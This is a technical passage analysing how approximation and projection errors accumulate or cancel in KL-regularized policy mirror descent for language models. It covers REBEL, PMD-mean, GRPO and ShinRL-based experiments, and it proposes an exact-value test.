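Much of the language model literature penalizes the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, instead of from the previous policy. Write $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ for the weight of this penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the optimum for a single decision:

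$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda_{\text{ref}}}.$$

This formula contains one reward function and no sum of past value estimates. An algorithm may take thousands of gradient steps to reach the optimum, but the penalty itself does not make it accumulate estimates.

Some methods use both penalties. Measure the logits relative to the reference, $\xi=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the exact update is again

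$$\xi_{k+1}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_{\text{ref}}}\,\xi_k+\frac{1}{\lambda+\lambda_{\text{ref}}}\,q_k.$$

This is the recursion from the first section with $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the entropy weight $\tau$, since an entropy bonus is a penalty towards a uniform reference. Errors that vary between iterations are averaged over about $(\lambda+\lambda_{\text{ref}})/\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ iterations. With a fixed reward model, $\xi_k$ approaches $\hat r/\lambda_{\text{ref}}$, and averaging does not reduce the reward model's error.

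A fixed reference also reduces the harm from errors by making the policy less sensitive to them. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the fact that a policy's loss on the penalized objective is $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Once the error in the Q-function is smaller than $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$, the loss grows with the square of the error. For a single decision, the loss is approximately the variance of the error divided by $2\lambda_{\text{ref}}$, so an error with standard deviation 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.005 at $\lambda_{\text{ref}}=1$. A penalty this strong also keeps the optimal policy close to the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unchanged reference policy is already within 0.125 of the optimum on the penalized objective.

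Training on accumulated data can still average out errors. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to preferences between responses. Each round, the online version fits the policy to all the feedback so far, then samples new responses and adds them to the dataset. Independent errors in the feedback average out in the fit, as they do with the stored returns of Lazić and colleagues.

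### Regression on log-probability ratios

The exact update relative to the previous policy is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}-\log Z_k(x),\qquad Z_k(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\exp\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is easy to compute for any sampled response. The partition function $Z_k(x)$, which makes the new probabilities sum to one, is an average over all possible responses.

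Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, remove it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Their algorithm minimizes the average of

$$\Big(\lambda\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2.$$

REBEL's loss uses the comparison between sampled actions from the previous section, so the update is exact if the loss is zero for every pair. Otherwise, the loss measures the projection error in units of value during training, at least on the sampled pairs.

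Before the first gradient step, the squared error equals the squared difference in reward. A large $\lambda$ therefore cannot by itself amplify the error of a fit that improves on this starting point, as with the class limit derived earlier. A single Gauss–Newton step on this loss linearizes the log-probabilities around the old weights and gives the natural policy gradient.

Gao and colleagues assume that the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ iterations. The best of the resulting policies then falls short of any comparator by at most the order of

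$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparator's probability for a response and the probability with which the training data contain it. They expect $\epsilon$ to be small because transformers are flexible enough to represent the required policies. They add that a small average error does not make the fit accurate for every response, and that it almost certainly will not be.

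The coefficient $C$ depends heavily on the comparator. Suppose the data come from a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time. A comparator that keeps only the policy's correct responses, in their existing proportions, has $C=100$, so an error of 0.01 in units of value contributes about 0.1 to the bound. A comparator that makes each token of one 100-token response 10% more likely has a ratio of nearly 14,000 for that response. Like AMPO's bound, this one limits only the size of the error, so it cannot account for cancellation.

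REBEL's main experiments used the TL;DR task, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 70.2% of the comparisons and PPO won 67.4%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 78.1% and PPO won 77.6%, though the PPO result came from another team's run.

A test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more relevant to how repeated rewards add up. In each of three iterations, the current model answered every prompt in the dataset, and the same reward model scored the responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 22.9% to 48.3% in the first iteration, then was 50.0% and 49.7% in the next two. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the score rose from 22.3 to 34.5, then fell to 30.4 and 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training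 prompts. Reusing the same reward model would have the same effect, because each iteration pushes the policy further towards that model's mistakes. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

### Replacing the partition function by the mean reward

Kimi K1.5 and K2, language models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use a simpler regression. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, call it PMD-mean. It replaces $\log Z_k(x)$ by $\bar r(x)/\lambda$, where $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward under the old policy, and minimizes

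$$\frac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r(x)}{\lambda}\Big)^2.$$

PMD-part estimates $Z_k$ itself. It agrees with PMD-mean when $\lambda$ is large compared with the range of rewards. When $\lambda$ is small, $\log Z_k$ is much larger than $\bar r/\lambda$, so PMD-mean's targets are inconsistent with any probability distribution.

The numbers below are the factors by which each method multiplies a response's probability, for a prompt with a 10% success rate, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\lambda=0.1$.

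| | Correct response | Incorrect response | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL update | 10.0 | 0.0005 | 99.96% |
| PMD-mean's targets | 8,100 | 0.37 | impossible |
| PMD-mean's best fit | 7.5 | 0.28 | 75% |

Correct responses that already have 10% of the probability cannot become 8,100 times more likely. The fitted policy is therefore a compromise that does not approach the exact update, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

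Xu and colleagues derive the compromise in closed form with the Lambert $W$ function, the inverse of $we^w$. Write $u$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_{k+1}/\pi_k)$ of a response. Their solution is equivalent to

$$u+\frac{\zeta}{\lambda^2}\,e^u=\frac{r-\bar r}{\lambda},$$

where the constant $\zeta\ge0$ is the same for all responses to a prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. They also show that the same policy solves a different penalized problem,

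$$\max_p\ \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p;\pi_k)-\frac{\zeta}{2\lambda}\,\chi^2(p;\pi_k).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(p;\pi_k)$ is the average of $(p/\pi_k-1)^2$ under $\pi_k$. It penalizes large increases in probability far more than the KL divergence does. With rewards of 0 and 1, its weight doesn't vanish as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so PMD-mean still limits the step when the nominal KL penalty is negligible. When the success rate $p$ is low, PMD-mean reduces the probability of incorrect responses much less than the exact update does. For small $\lambda$, it multiplies their probability by about $e^{-p/\lambda}$, compared with $e^{-1/\lambda}/p$ in the exact update.

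Because $u$ is no longer linear in the reward, reward errors that sum to zero may not cancel. In the example, suppose noise raises a response's reward by 0.2 in one iteration and lowers it by 0.2 in the next, while another response has the mean reward both times. If $\zeta$ stays at its value from the table, the noisy response ends up 0.54 lower in log-odds. Independent noise thus systematically penalizes responses with variable rewards.

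The distortion shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ is large, the coefficient $\zeta/\lambda^2$ is about half the variance of the reward divided by $\lambda^2$, which is about 0.001 for a success rate of 50% and $\lambda=10$. PMD-mean then adds up rewards almost as the exact update does.

### A one-step bound that assumes realizability

Xu and colleagues bound how much of the ideal improvement survives a fit on $n$ sampled responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, let $J(\pi)$ now denote the expected reward, and suppose the ideal update removes a fraction $\eta_k$ of the remaining shortfall. Then, except with a small probability $\varphi$,

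$$1-J(\pi_{k+1})\le(1-\eta_k)\big(1-J(\pi_k)\big)+O\Big(e^{B_+/2}\Big[B\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\varphi)}{n}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{opt}}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}}\Big]\Big).$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, assumed finite in the proof. The error from incomplete optimization is $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, and the mean squared error of the estimated targets is $\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}$. $B$ bounds the absolute value of all log-ratios, and $B_+$ is an upper bound on their signed values.

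The exponential factor appears because the fit is accurate on average over the old policy's responses, while $J(\pi_{k+1})$ averages over the new policy's responses. If the new policy makes some responses 100 times as likely, errors on those responses count 100 times as much, and the factor is the square root of 100, or 10. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a small $\lambda$, the factor is about $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the current success rate, so the bound is weakest on hard prompts. Applying the bound repeatedly adds positive error terms, so errors from different iterations cannot cancel in the bound.

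The list of errors includes two of the three sources of $\delta$, limited data and unfinished optimization, but omits the limits of the policy class. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the ideal update at every iteration, so the error from this third source is zero. Without that assumption, even the best fit in $\Pi$ would have some error, and the same exponential factor would presumably multiply it.

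Under these assumptions, the analysis explains why PMD-mean can be more stable. Consider a prompt with a success rate of $p=2\%$, groups of 16 responses and $\lambda=0.05$. When a group contains one correct response, PMD-part's estimated target log-ratio for each incorrect response is $-17.3$. When a group contains no correct responses, which happens 72% of the time, the target is 0. PMD-mean's targets in the same two cases are $-1.3$ and 0. PMD-part has the larger ideal improvement per step, but its targets become reliable only with on the order of $1/p$ responses per prompt, or about 50 here.

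An error in $\log Z_k$ can distort the policy even though it shifts the targets for all responses to a prompt equally. The shift would be harmless if the network's logits were unconstrained, but a language model outputs normalized log-probabilities, and the regression uses only the sampled responses. If the targets for all of these are too low, the fit moves probability to responses that the algorithm has not sampled. REBEL avoids this problem by regressing on differences between responses to the same prompt, which cancels $\log Z_k$.

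### Experiments on mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 495 steps and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 300 on DAPO-Math-17k, which has about 17,000 math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and $-1$ otherwise. At each step, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems, then took 16 gradient steps on 32 problems each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, averaged over both years and 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for outdated samples at the level of whole responses.

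| Method | KL weight | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | – | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | – | 18.49 | – |
| PMD-mean | 0.005 | 19.58 | – |
| PMD-mean | 0.01 | 17.55 | 42.55 |
| PMD-mean | 0.02 | 19.58 | – |
| PMD-mean | 0.1 | – | 44.01 |

PMD-mean clearly beat GRPO with both models, but it led GSPO by only 0.05 points on the larger one. On the smaller model, its results varied by 2 points between KL weights with no trend, and this variation is larger than its advantage over the on-policy gradient. PMD-part was very unstable and could collapse even at a much larger KL weight.

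The on-policy gradient method samples new responses before every gradient step and has no KL penalty. Its result suggests that PMD-mean outperforms GRPO on the smaller model mainly because it handles outdated samples better, so the advantage is not evidence that errors averaged out. It is still useful in practice, because PMD-mean needed less than a quarter of the on-policy method's time per token.

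The nominal KL weights are also a poor measure of how far the policy actually moves. At $\lambda=0.005$ and a success rate of 50%, PMD-mean's target log-ratios are 200 and $-200$. No model can get near these in 16 gradient steps, each on different problems. At the old policy's parameters, the gradient of PMD-mean's loss is the ordinary policy gradient divided by $\lambda$, and it stays close to that while the log-ratios are small compared with their targets. An optimizer such as Adam largely removes the factor $1/\lambda$ because it rescales gradients. The runs with small KL weights are therefore closer to a policy gradient method with outdated samples than to mirror descent with a completed refit.

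Unfinished optimization then makes up nearly all of $\delta$. This isn't necessarily harmful, since a uniform shortfall is equivalent to a larger KL weight. If a typical log-ratio moved by 0.1 per step instead of by 200, the effective $\lambda$ would be 10.

The small model's run went through the dataset 15 times, so each problem contributed 15 groups of responses, whose sampling errors could partly cancel. Errors from an incorrect answer key would not cancel, because they would recur in every pass.

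### Can a network represent the exact update?

Realizability looks plausible at the level of whole responses, where the update just multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$. A language model, however, chooses one token at a time. For an unfinished response $h$ and a possible next token $a$, the exact update is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)}=\log\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\mid h,a\big]-\log\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\mid h\big].$$

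Both expectations are over all the ways the old policy might finish the response. To compute the new probability of a token, the network must estimate how likely the old policy is to succeed after choosing it. If one opening succeeds 2% of the time and another 1%, the exact update at a small $\lambda$ doubles the probability of the first relative to the second. To represent this update, the network must distinguish those success rates in a single forward pass, before it has written any of the working.

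On a hard problem, the network may be unable to represent the exact update. Suppose the task is to factor a large number, and the old policy sometimes guesses the answer immediately. With a small $\lambda$, the exact update moves nearly all the probability of wrong guesses to correct responses, including correct guesses. A network that could represent this policy for every such number would be able to factor without any working. If the network can't do that, the best policy it can represent may stop guessing and write out a calculation instead.

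The same dependence on the future arises with a fixed reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gives the optimal policy for problems with a fixed number of steps, the case closest to token-by-token generation. At every step, this policy multiplies the reference probability by the exponential of a Q-function that includes all later rewards and penalties. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy class contains this optimum, but note that a policy of their log-linear form may lack an explicit token-by-token factorization, even if the reference model has one. Their assumption concerns only one policy, whereas mirror descent requires the class to contain the exact update at every iteration.

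The output layer imposes a separate limit, called the softmax bottleneck. It computes the logits of all tokens from a hidden state that might have 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The matrix of logits, with one row per context and one column per token, would then have rank at most 4,096. The earlier class of logits $u(s)v(a)$, which did not contain the sum of two value estimates, is the extreme case in which the hidden state is a single number.

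The limit is much less severe when the hidden state has thousands of dimensions. In a typical context only a few tokens are plausible, and a suitable hidden state can usually give them almost any relative logits. That hidden state also determines the logits of the unlikely tokens, and errors in those logits can go almost unnoticed until later rewards favour one of those tokens.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of a larger matrix. Each row corresponds to the beginning of a text, and each column to a continuation paired with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token given the beginning followed by the continuation. The softmax bottleneck does not force this matrix to have low rank.

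They found that the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each additional rank contributes, decay roughly as a power of their position. For OLMo-7b, an open language model, the exponent was about 0.536. If the exponent is above $1/2$, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but if it is below $1/2$, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training, not the architecture.

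An exponent of 0.536 is barely above the threshold. If the power law held exactly, the best rank-500 approximation of a matrix with 10,000 rows would miss about a quarter of its squared Frobenius norm. The logits have a strong low-rank component and a long tail of smaller singular values.

These measurements describe what trained models compute, not what they could compute after an update, so a low measured rank is no evidence that the models cannot represent the exact update. It would be more relevant to measure the rank of the token-level correction above across many contexts, and the part of that correction that a trained network misses.

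In the two-state example, the sum $A+B$ did not fit because the two matrices distinguished the states in different ways. Golowich and colleagues also found that the low-rank approximations of different language models share much of the structure that relates one beginning to another, which favours realizability. If successive policies in one training run share even more of this structure, their sum needs few additional dimensions. However, the overlap is only partial, and a reward can require a distinction that the pretrained model never made.

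### Small steps from a pretrained model

The best defence of realizability doesn't require a network to represent every possible update. It only requires the updates that occur in training to stay close to the pretrained model. For small changes in the weights $\theta$,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x).$$

This is a log-linear policy whose features are the gradients at $\theta_0$. Such a class is closed under addition, so the KL weight does not amplify the refitting error. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that language model post-training operates in this regime, which theorists call lazy or kernel training.

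With billions of weights, the approximation has billions of features, so it can usually match the targets exactly for any realistic number of sampled responses. Its values for other responses may still be wrong, but Gao and colleagues note that for this kind of approximation the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, provided that the features can express the reward.

The argument depends on the total distance from the pretrained model, though, not the size of each step, because small steps in the same direction add up. If the gradients change noticeably along the way, the features are no longer fixed, and a refit can distort what earlier refits stored. In the rank-one example, dividing the same change into smaller refits made the final policy worse. A short run that adjusts style may well stay in the linear regime. It is less clear that fixed features suffice for a long run that raises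 success on hard problems from 1% to 50%, which requires increasing the log-odds of success by 4.6.

### Methods that never compute the target

GRPO and similar policy gradient methods do not fit the exact update, so they do not need a policy that can represent it. In Rad and colleagues' formulation, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and takes a gradient step that makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. It has no target policy, so it has no refitting error from missing one. This resembles aiming for the best policy in the class, and averaging can happen only in the weights, over many small steps.

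The result differs from KL-regularized policy iteration even without approximation. Let $z$ be the log-odds of an incorrect response to a prompt and $p$ its probability. The exact KL update lowers $z$ by $J/\lambda$ on average per iteration. In the simplified model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO lowers it at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)},$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With a perfect checker, $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average step at a success rate of 1% is only a fifth of the step at 50%. GRPO still accumulates evidence in the logits, but the weight of each piece depends on the policy at the time.

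GRPO also changes the relative probabilities of correct responses. An exact KL update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. In the simplified model, GRPO instead converges to the kind of correct solution that was most likely at the start.

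## Evidence on whether the errors cancel

In practice, how much a refitted policy gains from averaging depends on whether the errors in successive value estimates vary enough to offset each other, and on whether successive projection errors cancel, persist or grow. A few experiments provide evidence about the errors in value estimates, but published measurements of projection error are hard to find.

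### What returns can and cannot show

*Leverage the Average* includes deep-network experiments on small control tasks and Atari games alongside its theorems. Vieillard and colleagues built several variants of DQN. Some trained a separate policy network, which either maximized the KL-penalized objective by gradient steps or imitated its closed-form solution. Another instead trained a second network to follow the moving average of the Q-functions and used the softmax of that network's output as the policy, so it had no separate policy network.

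These experiments compared returns, and a higher return can come from cancelled errors, smaller policy steps or a better fit. The MinAtar scores of StaQ and M-DQN have the same limitation. An experiment needs the exact Q-function to measure the errors directly.

*ShinRL* (Kitamura and Yonetani, 2021) is a software library for this purpose. It includes a maze and versions of CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum with few enough states to list. The library stores the rewards and transition probabilities for every state–action pair in matrices, and uses them to compute the exact Q-function of any policy, the optimal Q-function and how often a policy visits each state.

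In one of their case studies, they trained DQN on MountainCar twice, once without random exploration and once with a random action 10% of the time. Both agents solved the task with almost the same training loss, so the usual metrics did not distinguish them. The agent without exploration underestimated the optimal values in many places, while the other agent overestimated them. Double Q-learning, which trains two Q-functions on different samples, made the values more accurate except for some state–action pairs that the agent had never visited.

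These are errors at the end of training, so they do not show whether the same errors recurred throughout, but they make independent, zero-mean errors seem less likely. DQN's training target takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which biases it upwards at every iteration, and a state-action pair missing from the data gets no correction at any iteration.

Kitamura and Yonetani also tested value iteration in the maze with Gaussian noise added to every update. With a KL penalty, the algorithm easily reached the optimum despite the noise, while an entropy bonus mattered less. This agrees with the averaging theorem for independent errors, but the noise had mean zero by design, so the test doesn't show whether a network's errors are independent.

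### Successive evaluation errors

Davey and colleagues used ShinRL to examine the errors of a trained network. They give two reasons to expect the errors to be correlated between iterations. The network that fits one Q-function is often the starting point for the next, and successive replay buffers share many transitions.

Their experiment used Pendulum and MountainCar. At each iteration, a neural network took 5,000 gradient steps towards targets computed from the previous Q-estimate. The policy update was exact in every state, with $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.03$, so $\beta$ was about 0.97 and the averaging window about 34 iterations. They then plotted

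$$\Big\|\sum_{i<M}w_i\,\epsilon_{k-i}\Big\|_\infty-\|\epsilon_k\|_\infty,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are proportional to $\beta^i$ and add up to 1. This is the largest entry of the weighted average of the last $M$ errors minus the largest entry of the latest error. Over 50 seeds, this difference became negative as training went on. The average error was therefore smaller than the latest one, despite the reasons to expect correlation. The paper shows the difference only as curves and gives no sizes in the text.

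A negative difference is weak evidence of independence. The table shows how much of an error of size 1 remains after averaging, if the correlation between errors decays geometrically with the number of iterations between them. The last row is for an error with a constant part.

| Correlation between successive errors | Remaining at $\lambda=1$ | Remaining at $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
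| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Half the variance constant, the rest independent | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every entry is below 1, so every row would produce a negative difference in the experiment. A larger KL weight still removes most of the error at a correlation of 0.9, but raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 removes almost none of it if half the variance is constant.

The difference can also be negative without any cancellation. Suppose the network makes the same pattern of error at every iteration, but the error grows by 1% each time. The weighted average is then about 25% smaller than the latest error because it includes older, smaller errors. If errors shrink during training, the plot understates the cancellation. Dividing the size of the weighted average error by the weighted average of the errors' sizes would avoid both problems. This ratio is 1 when the same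 pattern of error recurs, whether or not it grows. In this experiment, it would be about 0.12 if the errors were independent and equal in size.

Errors can average out in the largest-entry norm even when they all have the same sign. If a network overestimates one randomly chosen state–action pair out of 100 by 1 at each iteration, the largest entry of the average will usually be below 0.1. This is a real gain under the theorem, because no pair has a large average error.

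It is also unclear which error the curves represent. In value iteration, $\epsilon_k$ is the error of a single Bellman step. But Davey and colleagues also describe computing the exact Q-function of the current policy. If the curves show the distance from that function, they include the gap that value iteration has not yet closed. This gap changes slowly, so it would make the errors look more correlated than the fitting errors are.

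Davey and colleagues give the most defensible reading, that errors can cancel even in simple environments. The experiment does not show how much of the error is constant, and the constant part limits the benefit of a large KL weight. Because the policy update was exact, the experiment also provides no evidence about $\delta$.

### The missing record of projection error

A limited search found no published measurement of how projection error changes over successive iterations. The search did not cover language model training, where such a measurement may exist.

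Some theoretical work comes close to defining one. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) trains the policy network with an actor loss that compares the new logits with the old logits plus the scaled Q-estimate. This loss is the mean square of $\delta$ on the sampled data, so the algorithm already computes the size of the projection error. A lemma bounds the effect of the inexact update by $2\sqrt{C\,\mathcal L}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the actor loss and $C$ is a coefficient for how well the data cover the relevant states.

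The mean square contains no information about cancellation, because squaring removes the sign. But one step before the bound, the proof contains the signed quantity

$$\sum_a\delta_{k+1}(s,a)\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi''(a\mid s)\big)$$

for two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi''$. If $\pi'$ is the optimal policy and $\pi''$ the current one, this shows whether the refit moved the logits towards the optimal actions or away from them. Recorded at every iteration, it could show whether harmful and helpful refits offset each other.

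It is also unclear how $\delta$ depends on $\lambda$. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* predicts closer tracking at a larger KL weight, but the two StaQ baselines that train an actor with a KL penalty used the same weight, so comparing their scores does not test this prediction.

### A test with exact values

ShinRL would make a direct test cheap. An environment with 10,000 state–action pairs needs about 40 megabytes to store 1,000 Q-functions in single precision. The experiment would keep the exact sum in a table and refit a policy network beside it:

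1. Compute the exact Q-function of the current network policy and store it as $q_k$.
2. Compute the target $\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k$ for every state and action, where $\xi_k$ are the network's own logits.
3. Refit the network with the usual data and number of gradient steps.
4. Record $\delta_{k+1}$, the new logits minus the target, after subtracting its mean over actions in each state.
5. Add $\alpha q_k$ to $\beta$ times the table, which gives the logits of the exact sum.

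If the table starts from the network's initial logits, the gap between the network and the table is always $\sum_i\beta^{k-i}\delta_{i+1}$, the accumulated projection error. Differences in data don't contribute to this gap, because the table and the network share the same Q-functions. A separate run that acts with the exact policy would show how much the refits reduce return.

An unfinished refit shortens the whole step by the same proportion, which only acts like a larger KL weight. The analysis should remove this shortfall before checking whether the errors persist. Regressing $\delta_{k+1}$ on the intended step, which is the target minus $\xi_k$, gives the size of the shortfall, and the residual is the part of the error that changes the direction of the update.

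For each state–action pair, the mean of the remainder over iterations measures the persistent part of the error, and the remainder's autocorrelation shows how long the other errors last. The result is easier to interpret in a run without an entropy bonus, where the accumulated error grows in proportion to the number of iterations $k$ if the same error recurs, and as $\sqrt k$ if the errors are independent. It stays bounded if later refits reverse earlier errors, and grows faster than $k$ if the refits get worse as the sum becomes more complicated. The exact logit gaps grow roughly in proportion to $k$ once the values settle, so errors that grow as $\sqrt k$ eventually become unimportant.

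To measure the effect of the KL weight, the experiment would repeat the run at, say, $\lambda=1$, 10 and 100, starting from the same network weights, and plot the size of $\delta$ against $\lambda+\tau$ on logarithmic axes. A slope of $-1$ means that the error shrinks in proportion to the step and the KL weight does not amplify it, while a slope of 0 means full amplification. Solving the proximal objective to a fixed accuracy should give a slope of $-1/2$. A log-linear policy refitted by least squares can serve as a check on the code, because its projection error should shrink exactly in proportion to the step for a given Q-estimate.

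Two extra refits from the same starting weights can identify the source of the error. One would train on all states until the loss stops falling, and the other would train just as long on only the sampled states. The first approximates the best fit in the policy class, although gradient descent may stop at a poor local optimum. The difference between the two extra refits comes from missing data, and the difference between the sampled-state refit and the ordinary one comes from unfinished optimization. The next iteration would use only the ordinary refit.

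The Q-functions so far are exact, so there are no evaluation errors to cancel. To test whether averaging still cancels errors after the refit, the experiment would add independent Gaussian noise to each $q_k$, as Kitamura and Yonetani did, and give the exact and refitted runs the same noise. At $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.03$, the exact sum retains about 12% of the noise. Repeating the refitted run over many seeds would show how much noise its logits retain. They could retain less, because a smooth network filters out some noise that is unrelated between neighbouring states. Runs without the added noise would show how much variation comes from the refits.

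### What the four positions predict

The four approaches to projection error lead to different expectations for this test.

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Store past Q-functions | The accumulated error grows with $\lambda$, and the exact policy earns more | The refitted policy earns as much at every $\lambda$ |
| Accept an error floor | More neurons and gradient steps make $\delta$ negligible | $\delta$ levels off while it still changes which action ranks first |
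| Aim at the best policy in the class | $\delta$ may stay large, but the return is close to the best the network can achieve | Training from other starting weights finds a much better policy |
| Carry the sum in a value network | The fitting error, in units of value, does not grow with $\lambda$ | The error grows with the range of the network's outputs |

As the three-state example showed, a large, persistent $\delta$ would not by itself refute the view that the agent should aim for the best policy in its class. Testing that view requires comparing the agent's return with the best return the same network can achieve. The exact return and its gradient can be computed from ShinRL's matrices, so the experiment could include optimizing the return directly from several starting points. The result would be only a lower bound on the best return, but finding a much better policy than the agent's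 would be clear evidence that the agent had reached a poor local optimum.

Arguing for an error floor requires comparing $(\lambda+\tau)\delta$ with the difference in value between the two best actions. An error of 0.01 logits at $\lambda=100$ corresponds to a value error of about 1, which is negligible if the best action leads by 20 and serious if it leads by 0.1. A single summary over all states could hide this variation, so the comparison should focus on states that a good policy visits.

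To test the value network, the experiment would train a second network on $\beta$ times its own previous output plus $q_k$, using the same Q-functions and the same number of gradient steps. If this network's error, which is already in units of value, rises tenfold when $\lambda$ does, the conversion from logits to values provides no benefit.

Which position is right may depend on the KL weight. At $\lambda=1$, a network may track the exact sum so closely that storing past estimates doesn't help, while at $\lambda=100$ the accumulated error may outweigh the noise that the longer average removes. The earlier formula for independent errors puts the best weight near the ratio of evaluation noise to refitting noise. The test would measure both kinds of noise and check whether the return is highest near that ratio.

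### An approximation for language models

A language model has too many possible responses to list, but its log-probability for any given response is easy to compute. When a program checks the answers, the reward is also known. An experiment could therefore fix a set of held-out prompts with, say, 64 responses each, and compute each response's log-probability at every saved checkpoint. The responses should come from both early and late checkpoints, so that they include solutions the model rarely produced at first.

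For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the difference in projection error is

$$\delta_{k+1}(y)-\delta_{k+1}(y')=\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\lambda}.$$

This is the case without a reference penalty. The partition function cancels, as it does in REBEL's loss. Adding the differences over $K$ updates also cancels the intermediate log-probabilities, so computing the accumulated error requires only the first and last models. The checkpoints between them show whether the same error recurred.

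The nominal $\lambda$ can be misleading, as in the runs of Xu and colleagues, where the optimizer could not come close to its targets. As in the small environment, regressing the log-ratio differences on the reward differences estimates the KL weight that the run actually used. The projection error that matters is the variation around the fitted line.

If two solutions have equal rewards, an exact update leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at any KL weight. This also holds with a penalty towards a fixed reference, provided that training started from the reference. Any change in the ratio is therefore projection error. If the log-ratio of two correct solutions moves by 0.05 per update, it typically moves by about 1 over 400 updates when the directions are random, but by 20 when the direction is always the same, at which point the policy effectively stops producing one of them.

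Response length could produce a persistent change of this kind. If each update raises the log-probability of every token by 0.001 too much, a 500-token solution gains 0.2 in log-probability relative to an equally good 300-token solution at every update. Rounding errors can accumulate over tokens in the same way, so all checkpoints should be scored with the same software at high numerical precision.

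For GRPO, these measurements would describe how far it departs from mirror descent, not how well it fits a target. For a regression method such as REBEL, a small residual on training responses and a large one on held-out responses would suggest that data is limited. If both residuals stayed large after many more gradient steps, that would suggest that the network cannot represent the update. Experiments should also record held-out accuracy, because a model that misses the exact update may still be improving towards the best policy it can represent.
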